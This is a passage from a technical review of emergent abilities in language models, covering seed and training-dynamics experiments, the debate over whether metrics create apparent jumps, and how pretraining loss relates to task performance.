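Two peaks in accuracy could come from exact-match scoring, which fails an answer for a single wrong digit. To check this, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any token of each correct answer and averaged it over the test questions. This measure changes continuously with the model's output probabilities, and it still had two peaks at the sizes where accuracy was most clearly split. Exact-match scoring can exaggerate a small difference between models, but it cannot separate their losses into two groups.

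Repeating this with large language models would take too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues reset the final attention layer and output layer of a trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to random values. They then continued training it on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, using 80 different resets for each mixing ratio. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero. At 10%, the models split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring at or above 25%, the score for random guessing. When the share of MMLU questions was above 20%, all models scored about 25% or higher.

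At the 10% ratio, the MMLU losses also fell into two groups across seeds, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss had one smooth peak across the same seeds. Models scoring near zero had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so the two groups differ mainly in whether they learned the answer format, rather than in knowledge. Resetting one layer of a trained model also introduces less randomness than pretraining from scratch.

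Their grammar experiment suggests one reason why seeds can matter so much, which is that the seed can determine which rule a model learns when the source examples fit more than one. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and an incorrect rule, which moves the first one. Other sentences in the training data favored one rule or the other. When 10% of those sentences favored the correct rule, some of the 80 seeds produced models that scored zero on test sentences where the rules disagree, and others produced models that scored 80 to 100%.

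Seed effects also occur in larger models. A 2025 study in the *Physics of Language Models* series trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. It reported large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the initial weights varied.

### When capabilities appear within a training run

The seed can also change when a capability appears during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The tasks included completing a string that had already appeared once, repeating a word fragment, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

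A capability counted as acquired at the first checkpoint where the correct next token was the model's most likely output. On the string-copying task, this checkpoint varied widely between models of the same size trained with different seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. On average, larger models acquired the capabilities earlier.

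The probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous metric, so the jump does not come from counting only the top answer. For most of training, though, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens, so a steep but smooth rise between two checkpoints would look the same. Baherwani and colleagues also followed one test prompt at a time because the jump comes at different times in training for different prompts. Accuracy averaged over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually.

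A date within a run is not a threshold in sample size, because the number of samples, the number of weight updates and the total computation all increase together. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, separated some of these. An induction head is a part of a transformer that copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size, which is the number of sequences per update, and the context length, which is the number of tokens per sequence. They found that

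tokens seen when induction heads form ∝ (batch size)^0.63 × (context length)^0.38.

With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives an apparent threshold of about 46 million tokens for a batch size of 16 and about 407 million for a batch size of 512, an almost ninefold difference for the same text and task. The number of updates needed falls as the batch grows. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference to the timing, unlike in the copying task. The timing also varied little across three seeds, so large random delays are not universal.

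### Learning where to look

A transformer predicts each token from a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens. Each attention head calculates a set of these weights, called its attention pattern. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether a model lacks a capability because its attention patterns are wrong. They ran the same prompt through the last checkpoint before the capability appeared and the first one after. They then copied one head's attention pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, leaving everything else unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose.

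Copying the attention patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints. In the string-copying example, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy. The test shows that attention was the main missing part just before the jump. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the plateau, because the two checkpoints were adjacent and the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt.

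Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighboring numbers in a list, using 256 new examples at every step. The loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the share of attention on the right inputs had been rising gradually before the drop. Multiplying the attention on those inputs by ten during training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 lengthened it. When they started a new run with attention layers from a trained model, the plateau disappeared. Starting with the other layers already trained did not help.

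A feedback loop explains the long wait. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a simple model in which only one of T tokens matters and each token is a list of d numbers. At first the model gives that token 1/T of its attention, so the weights that process it get a weak training signal. The attention improves only as those weights improve, and each then speeds up the other, much like the two multiplied numbers in Nam and colleagues' parity model. The time spent on the plateau is roughly proportional to

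T × √d × log(T × √d).

In a standard two-layer transformer, the measured plateau grew as T^0.80 and d^1.29, so the simple model predicts the trend correctly but not the exponents.

Baherwani and colleagues tested context length and sparsity, the share of earlier tokens that matter, in two artificial tasks. In the "linear map" task, the input is a string of S zeros and ones. Each output digit records whether a fixed set of s input digits contains an odd or even number of ones. With S = 16 and s = 3, a one-layer transformer's loss fell in a series of sudden drops, which they traced to individual output digits.

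With S = 8, the models learned the task for every s. With S = 16, they struggled when each output depended on about half of the inputs. With S = 32, almost none made progress in 10,000 steps unless s was 1 or 32. The number of possible sets probably explains part of the difficulty, since there are 560 ways to choose three digits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight.

The other task used cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbors. The rule is equally simple at every row length, but longer rows gave longer plateaus. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention toward the right three cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length, so these plateaus came from the difficulty of finding the relevant cells. The architecture also mattered. MLP-Mixer,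 which uses fixed learned weights to combine positions, learned the linear map about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on cellular automata.

Slow attention learning can also produce a plateau when there is no web text to compete for capacity. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies alone. The loss on the facts stayed at the level of a model with no information about individuals, then fell. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the dataset, so the number of times each person appeared before it ended stayed about the same. The plateau disappeared when the researchers supplied attention patterns from a model that had already passed it.

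Longer training ends this kind of plateau, but it did not end the one Gu and colleagues saw at a ratio of 0.2, even though the data were of the same kind. Knowing the task is therefore not enough to identify the cause of a plateau.

### Testing the regression account directly

Controlled experiments on small models are useful for refuting general claims. A single model that fails after 3,000 exposures shows that many exposures do not guarantee learning, and a set of seeds whose results split even on a continuous loss shows that scoring does not produce every jump. These experiments can't show how common such effects are in the largest models, or where the thresholds lie. GPT-3 was already more than 400 times the size of the largest model that Baherwani and colleagues studied, and the capabilities they tested were elementary. Artificial tasks also tend to isolate one skill, while most benchmarks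 need several.

The experiments differ in what they can locate:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What the result locates |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Mixing ratio, model size, training length | A critical ratio and a critical model size |
| Chan and colleagues | Mixing ratio, and with it the number of task examples | A critical ratio, within a factor of ten |
| Zhao and colleagues | Seed, model size, data mixture | The odds of success in each condition |
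| Baherwani and colleagues | Seed, model size; context length and sparsity in artificial tasks | The time at which a capability appears in a run |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Batch size, context length, model size | Tokens seen when induction heads form |
| *How do language models learn facts?* | Number of people in the data | Length of the plateau in a run |

None of these experiments varies only the number of source samples. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) did vary the size of the dataset in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*. Their models generalised only when the dataset exceeded a critical size, and the transition was smoother on language data. The critical size was larger for larger models, whereas in the biography experiments larger models could learn facts that appeared less often. Zhu and colleagues studied the change from memorising the training set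 to generalising beyond it, and chose initial weights and regularisation that made this change easy to see. Whether error on a separate target falls later than error on the source is a different question.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of 16 examples, each sequence drawn from one linear regression problem. The transformer had to predict every answer from the examples before it. The training data (the source) contained a limited number of distinct problems, and the test data (the target) consisted of new ones. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of distinct training problems but kept the model and the total number of training sequences, 128 million, fixed.

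With about 64 training problems, the model's squared error on new problems first fell below that of the best predictor for the training problems, and it kept falling gradually as the number of problems grew. A sharper threshold in the variety of the data appeared between 16,384 and 32,768 problems. Below that range, training on more sequences from the same problems made the model rely more on the problems it had seen, whereas above it, more sequences improved its predictions on new problems.

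A direct test of the regression account would fix the model and the source distribution, vary only the number of source samples, and measure a continuous target error. It could start with artificial data whose variances are known, so that researchers can calculate the threshold before training. With a = 2 and a noise variance of 1, the formula d0³ gives about 8,000 samples for d0 = 20 and 64,000 for d0 = 40. The formula omits constants, so the eightfold ratio is a safer prediction than either number.

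The true weights would have to lie mostly in the later of the first d0 directions, because a problem with evenly spread weights has hardly any plateau. Doubling the sample size repeatedly from 500 to about 500,000 would give 11 points, enough to distinguish a kink from a steep step. With 50 seeds per point, researchers could plot every run as well as the average. They would need to tune the step size at each sample size, as the theory requires, and compare runs with equal numbers of updates to runs trained until the loss stops falling.

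Quadrupling the noise variance should then raise the threshold fourfold, and extra passes over the same samples should not move it unless slow training is causing the plateau. If only a larger model ended the plateau, the cause would be limited capacity. A neural network might also end the plateau earlier than the formula predicts by reshaping its features, which would limit how far the regression account applies to networks.

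The same design would work on text, using random subsets of one corpus at a fixed mixing ratio and a rare skill as the target. Nobody could calculate the threshold for text in advance, so this version would test the shape of the curve and the effect of extra passes, but not the formula for n0.

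## Re-scoring language models: is the jump produced by the metric?

Most of the evidence on sudden gains in large language models comes from published families of models scored on fixed tests, not from experiments that vary the training data. Researchers argued over those scores mainly in 2022 and 2023, about models that are now several generations old. Their question of whether the models' answers changed abruptly, or only the score did, still applies to any benchmark with a sudden rise.

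### Tasks and model sizes in the 2022 evidence

Wei and colleagues collected results for OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each prompt contained a few worked examples, followed by a new question for the model to answer. For six of the reported jumps, the table compares the last model size that scored near chance with the first that scored clearly above it.

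| Family and task | Near chance | Above chance | Ratio of parameters | Ratio of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, short arithmetic | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 | 1 |
| GPT-3, MMLU | 13 billion | 175 billion | 13 | 1 |
| LaMDA, short arithmetic | 29 billion | 69 billion | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Gopher, answering truthfully | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 39 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla, MMLU | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 10 | 6.7 |
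| PaLM, word meaning in context | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 | 1 |

In four of the six rows, the larger model is at least about nine times the size of the smaller one. With no model in between, the true curve could be a sudden step or a rise spread across the gap. In the LaMDA and Chinchilla rows, the amount of data changed along with model size, so those jumps can't be attributed to parameter count alone.

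The last row shows that a flat curve is easy to misread. GPT-3 failed the word-meaning task at every size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later passed with the same general design at a larger scale.

Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced test suite, by the shape of their curves, which two of the researchers judged by eye. They listed 67 tasks as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as flat, and the other 40 fitted none of these groups. They put a task about the periodic table in the smooth group, although other researchers have used it as an example of emergence.

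Model size was not the only factor. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. PaLM was also trained on 780 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, so the quantity of data may have mattered too.

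### BIG-bench's breakthrough score

The creators of BIG-bench proposed a number to replace judgment by eye. They called it breakthroughness, and paired it with a measure of how closely a curve follows a straight line. With the models in order of size, and a "step" meaning the change in score from one model to the next,

breakthrough score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps).

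The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest score does. A curve that makes most of its gain in one step has a small median step and therefore a high breakthrough score.

Four models that score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% give a result of 3, because the range is 60 points and every step is 20. Berti and colleagues give the example of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, for which the result is 8.5. For 1%, 2%, 1% and 90%, it is 89. The last two curves both end with a jump of at least 70 points, but their results differ about tenfold because the smaller models improve a little in one and hardly at all in the other. The number of models also matters, since a straight line through 13 model sizes gives a result of 12.

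Chance differences between training runs add to the problem. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed produced a sharp breakthrough and another a nearly linear curve, even though both used the same data and settings.

### How exact-match scoring sharpens a smooth improvement

The BIG-bench paper had reported that some jumps disappeared when a task gave partial credit. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned that observation into a mathematical argument and tested its predictions.

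Suppose a correct answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring requires all of them to be right, which happens with probability p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p). For L = 10:

| p | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

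Going from 0.5 to 0.9 removes four of the five errors per answer, but the model still fails about two questions in three. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one more error per answer but more than doubles the score.

The formula p^L can be exact even when the steps are not independent. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, define p as the chance of getting a step right given that all earlier steps were right, so the formula is exact if that chance is the same at each step. Its slope is L × p^(L−1), so for ten steps, raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the score when p is 0.5 and about 6 points when p is 0.95.

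To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token on the task falls as a power law. With N parameters and constants c and k,

p = exp(−(c/N)^k), so exact match = exp(−L × (c/N)^k).

The negative logarithm of the exact-match score should therefore be a power law in N, and answer length cancels out when we compare two model sizes. We can check this with GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, which Berti and colleagues give as 1%, 8% and 80% for the models with about 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The negative logarithms are 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22, which imply an exponent k of 0.91 between the first two models and 0.93 between the last two.

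Using only the two smaller scores, this formula would have predicted 79% for the largest model, or between about 68% and 88% once rounding in the scores is considered. The best-known jump in the literature is therefore consistent with a smooth curve and with a forecast from smaller models, although this check was made in hindsight and uses only three points. The forecast also requires small models that score above zero. A score of 1% on 2,000 questions is 20 correct answers, which is enough for an estimate.

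Loss on addition fell surprisingly fast with model size. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for pretraining loss implies a fall of 18% between the two larger models, whereas the implied loss per token on addition fell 11-fold. The scoring rule therefore explains the shape of the jump but not why the model improved so much faster at addition than at text in general.

### Test sets too small to register success

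A test with 100 questions can't produce a score between 0 and 1%. If p = 0.5 and L = 10, the true exact-match accuracy is about 0.1%, and a model has a 91% chance of getting none of the 100 right. A 95% chance of at least one success would require about 3,000 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues identify the coarse resolution of small test sets as a second cause of apparent jumps. Small models appear to have no ability, so the first model with a measurable score seems to have gained it suddenly.

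Multiple-choice tests have a related problem, because guessing gives a score well above zero. On 100 questions with four options, guessing averages 25%, with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. A model whose true accuracy is 30% will often look random. The logical arguments task, one of the BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined closely, has only 32 questions, so each question is worth about three points.

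A third cause is having too few large models, as in the table of model sizes. Writing more test questions is easy, but filling the gaps between sizes requires training new models.

### Three tests of the argument, and the replies

In the first test, Schaeffer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. They then re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, removed or replaced to reach the right answer. That score improved steadily with size. With a larger set of questions, every model did better than chance even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

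These results refute the idea that the smaller models could not do the tasks at all. They are weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. Only four models were publicly available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Most of the rise in the exact-match score occurs between these two sizes, and re-scoring can't show what happens there.

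Berti and colleagues object to using edit distance to measure arithmetic skill. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 is only one token away, although it is wrong by 7,000. Conversely, 999 is close to 1,000 but shares no digits with it. Edit distance therefore measures how much of the written answer is right, and a model could improve its score by learning the last digit and the usual length of a sum. This weakens the claim that skill at addition grew smoothly but supports the narrower claim that the outputs improved smoothly.

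Their second objection is to the logarithmic axis in the plots with extra test data. On that axis, a rise from 10% to 100% is the same height as one from 0.1% to 1%, so a large practical gain can look like steady progress. Both kinds of axis are legitimate, since a logarithmic axis is the natural way to check for geometric decay and a linear one shows when a model becomes usable. Berti and colleagues also point out that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that no error bounds or statistical test support the claimed match between model and data.

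In the second test, a meta-analysis of BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the breakthrough score for each combination of task, metric and model family. Of 39 metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand, emergent abilities appeared under only 4 metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

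According to Berti and colleagues, the first part of this analysis counted only breakthrough scores above 100. They consider that too strict and suggest that scores of 20 or more might qualify. With four models, a score above 100 requires nearly flat performance before or after the jump. The hand-annotated list does not depend on the cutoff, and it supports the same conclusion. The 92% is weaker evidence the more common the two metrics are in BIG-bench as a whole. If they produced nine-tenths of all the curves, they would produce about nine-tenths of the emergent ones by chance.

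A jump in multiple-choice grade also needs more explanation than a jump in exact match. The grade on a single question jumps when the correct option becomes the most probable, but a benchmark averages over many questions. If these jumps occur at widely different model sizes, the average rises gradually. The average jumps only if many of them occur at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

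Schaeffer and colleagues then re-scored LaMDA on tasks where its multiple-choice grade had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct one. Berti and colleagues note that the re-scoring covered three tasks, one of which, matching Swahili and English proverbs, was not emergent under the original metric either.

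The paper also raises the problem of multiple comparisons. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, though the paper gives a figure of about a million. If one combination in a thousand looked emergent by chance, there would be about 88 false examples to choose from.

The third test created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any:

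- Small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs. Their squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.
- Transformers learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose with size, and the curve became much sharper when a success required several characters in a row to be right.
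- Convolutional networks showed the same effect on handwritten digits when a success required every digit in a set to be right.

This shows that a metric can produce a jump from smooth progress, but not how many of the reported jumps in language models arose that way.

### Tasks that stay abrupt under other metrics

Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation in 2022. They re-scored three text-generation tasks with every metric that BIG-bench provides, including several that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.

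However, partial credit does not make a metric linear. BLEU, a standard translation score, combines the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that match a reference text. If each word is right independently with probability p, those shares are about p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean, which BLEU uses, is about p^2.5. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise BLEU from about 0.18 to 0.77. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, a score for summaries, both fall sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly. A jump in BLEU is therefore weak evidence against their argument.

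The cross-entropy results are harder to dismiss. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers to six BIG-bench tasks for the LaMDA family. On all six, loss improved even among models whose accuracy was near chance, which supports the view that accuracy does not register some progress. But on the three generation tasks, the loss curve also bent at about the size where accuracy began to rise sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers at first increased together, then separated at about the size where accuracy rose.

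Loss and Brier score could improve together because larger models made less extreme predictions. Suppose a model answers two-option questions by picking an option at random and giving it a probability of 99%. It is right half the time, and its average loss is 2.3. A second model gives both options 50% on every question. It is no better at identifying the right answer, but its loss is only 0.69, and its Brier score is 0.25 compared with 0.49. Both metrics can therefore improve smoothly while the model learns nothing about the task. The gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers is also continuous, but its average does not improve with this change. On these three tasks, the gap stayed small and then grew.

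That pattern is the best evidence in the 2022 paper for a real change in LaMDA's behavior, though it comes from a few tasks and one training run per model size. Later work also found abrupt changes under continuous metrics. For example, Zhao and colleagues found them in their seed experiments, and Berti and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Du and co-authors found them using the Brier score.

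By contrast, a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang, summarized by Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition with model size on any of 12 benchmarks. It used two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models from many developers, trained on different data. If each model family has its own threshold, pooling them would produce a gradual curve, so the result can't rule out jumps within families.

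### What the mirage paper left open

The title of the 2023 paper and some of its publicity overstate its conclusions. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues write that large language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their argument is about some of those previously claimed. They accept that some jumps may be genuine and call the quantization model an interesting hypothesis. They couldn't query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so several of the jumps in the table of model sizes remain untested.

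They also do not claim that continuous metrics are always better. Users often need the whole answer to be right, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Someone who wants to know when a model will become useful or dangerous at such a task cares about the exact-match score. A rise in that score from 1% to 80% is just as large a practical change when the probability per token rose smoothly.

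The remaining disagreement is about prediction. Wei's first reason for taking emergence seriously, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, is that scaling curves from smaller models do not easily predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting, and that forecasters who prefer all-or-nothing scores may need very large test sets. Researchers can settle this for a given task by publishing a forecast of the exact-match score before training the larger model. If a continuous score improves smoothly but does not predict the exact-match score, the jump is just as surprising.

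### Smooth pretraining loss is a different kind of evidence

A smooth fall in pretraining loss does not show that a jump on a task comes from the scoring, although this is a common argument against emergence. Pretraining loss measures source error, which can fall smoothly while target error either falls smoothly or stays flat. Re-scoring the target task with a continuous metric does test for a scoring artefact.

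The regression model is a counterexample. Its target error is squared error, which is continuous and has no pass mark, so the scoring rule can't have caused the plateau.

The mathematical argument in the mirage paper comes close to treating loss on broad text and performance on the task as the same thing. It assumes that test loss falls smoothly with model size, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite scaling laws as one reason to expect this. But most of those laws describe average loss on broad text, whereas the p in p^L is the probability of the right token on the task itself. The paper's experiments avoid this problem because they re-score answers to the actual tasks.

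A plateau and a scoring effect can also occur together, as the invented values in the next table show. The loss per token on a task stays at 0.69 (p = 0.5) up to the threshold sample size n0, then falls in proportion to 1/n.

| Samples | Loss per token | p | Exact match, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| n0/10 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| n0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 2 × n0 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 5 × n0 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
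| 10 × n0 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The plateau is real, but exact match overestimates the sample size at which it ends. The loss per token starts to fall at n0 samples for both ten-token and twenty-token answers, while the exact-match score reaches 50% at L × n0 samples, where L is the answer length in tokens. A researcher who took the 50% point as the threshold would therefore estimate it ten times too high for ten-token answers and twenty times too high for twenty-token answers.

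### How to tell an artefact from a plateau

The following procedure needs the models' output probabilities as well as their final answers.

1. Calculate a continuous score on the target task for every model. For generated answers, use the loss per token on the correct answer. For multiple choice, use the difference in log-probability between the correct option and the best wrong one, since loss alone can improve when a model becomes less overconfident.
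2. Enlarge the test set until it can register rare successes. Detecting an accuracy of 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.
3. Use the probabilities to predict the exact-match score. Multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens gives the chance of a fully correct answer when the model samples its output, and averaging over questions gives the expected score. If the prediction matches a sharp rise while the continuous score improves steadily, the metric produced the jump.
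4. Look at easy and hard questions separately, as Zhao recommends in the monograph on deep learning theory. If scores on easy questions go 60, 50, 45 and 70 while scores on hard ones go 10, 20, 25 and 40, an even mixture goes 35, 35, 35 and 55. The mixture has a plateau that neither group has.
5. Repeat the test with different prompts and without worked examples. A jump that appears only with examples may reflect the ability to learn from a prompt, not the skill that the task is meant to measure.
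6. If the continuous score is still flat and then improves, add models between the last flat point and the first improved one, with several seeds at each. This can separate a kink from a steep rise and show whether individual runs jump.

| Exact-match score | Continuous score on the target | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, then a jump | Improves steadily throughout | Scoring artefact |
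| Zero on a small test, above zero on a large one | Improves steadily throughout | Test set too small |
| Flat, then a jump | Improves slowly, then faster | A real bend that the scoring exaggerates |
| Flat, then a jump | Flat, then improves | A plateau in target error |
| Flat throughout | Improves steadily | Progress that has not yet reached whole answers |

The procedure works with any measure of scale on the horizontal axis, including the amount of training data.

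## Does training loss predict task performance in language models?

Researchers plot task score against pretraining loss for many models to find out whether the score can stay flat while the loss falls smoothly. Pretraining loss corresponds to source error, and task score to target error. If language models behave like the regression example, some scores should stay at chance as the loss falls and start to rise only once the loss is below a certain level.

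### A threshold at a loss of about 2.2

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found this pattern on four of twelve tasks. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of text, four parts English to one part Chinese. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on six kinds of task in each language:

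| Kind of task | English test | Chinese test | Score as the loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Rises from the start |
| Choosing a plausible continuation | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Rises from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Rises from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Rises from the start |
| School and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | Flat until about 2.2 |
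| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | Flat until about 2.2 |

At a loss of 2.2, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11% (the geometric mean over all tokens). Accuracy on MMLU stayed near 25%, the score for guessing among four options, at losses above 2.2 and rose gradually as loss fell below that.

On every task, the points for the three model sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly scored about the same if they had the same loss. Du and colleagues then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These models also followed one curve per task, and all stayed close to chance on the exams and the word problems.

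To test whether the threshold was an artefact of scoring, they re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, here the sum of squared errors over all four options, improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less overconfident. No model did better than 0.75, the score for giving each option 25%, until its loss reached the threshold.

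Du and colleagues make the same objection to the 2023 mirage paper, in which jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that the paper divided the score by the number of options, so guessing between two options would score 0.25. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the smoother curve would be no evidence that the smaller models were making progress.

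Du and colleagues checked their results with continuous metrics only on the exams. They scored the word problems by exact match, which could by itself keep the score near zero until the model gets most steps right. The evidence for a real bend in these models' performance therefore comes from two of the four tasks.

### How far the regression result explains it

In the regression example, the plateau ends at a fixed level of source error, regardless of the noise. Du and colleagues report a result that looks similar and use it to redefine emergence. They call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

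The resemblance does not show that the two plateaus have the same cause, because other theories also predict a fixed level. In the quantization model, a network learns skills in order from most to least common. When it learns skill 100, it still lacks all the rarer skills, so its average error is the same whether too little data or too few parameters had limited it until then. A threshold in loss fits this theory as well as it fits one about low-variance directions.

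Four unrelated tasks would be unlikely to share the threshold of 2.2, because in regression, targets that depend on different directions leave their plateaus at different levels of source error. But these four tasks are partly related. GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, and MMLU and C-Eval are both collections of exam questions. Du and colleagues suggest that the four are harder than the other tasks. The multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain the shared threshold, because RACE uses a similar format and its score rises from the start.

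A fixed threshold in loss also does not mean a fixed threshold in sample size. Suppose the loss follows a three-term scaling law with invented constants,

loss = 1.7 + 0.4/N^(1/3) + 0.2/D^(1/3),

where N is the number of parameters in billions and D is the number of training tokens in trillions. Setting the loss to 2.2 and solving for D gives a different threshold for each model:

| Parameters | Loss with unlimited data | Tokens needed to reach 2.2 |
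|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 2.30 | Never reaches it |
| 1.5 billion | 2.05 | 2.3 trillion |
| 6 billion | 1.92 | 365 billion |
| 32 billion | 1.83 | 153 billion |

The smallest model has no threshold at all. An experimenter who tested only that model might conclude that the task is beyond language models.

### The training data set the relation between losses

The level of 2.2 applies only to the corpus and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that Du and colleagues used. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how the relation changes between training setups, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They put losses on both axes. The source loss is the loss on general text, and the target loss is the loss on the correct answers to a task's questions. For each setup, they fitted the curve

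target loss = K × (source loss − E1)^κ + E2,

where E1 and E2 are the lowest losses that models trained on those data could reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers. This is a power law between the two excess losses. In regression, the relation past the plateau has the same form, with κ equal to 1 + r.

They then changed one part of the setup at a time and retrained. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way, while changing the tokenizer usually moved it a little. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens, made little difference. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had no visible effect.

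Their results for models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, show how much the data matter. The general-text loss is an average over five collections of text, including the three used for training:

| Training data | Model | Loss on general text | Average loss on tasks | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
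| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text, but their loss on MMLU is about twice that of the models trained on educational pages. Pretraining loss therefore predicts task performance well among models trained on the same data, but poorly between models trained on different data. The same is true in the regression example, because the relation between source and target error depends on how the two distributions weight each direction.

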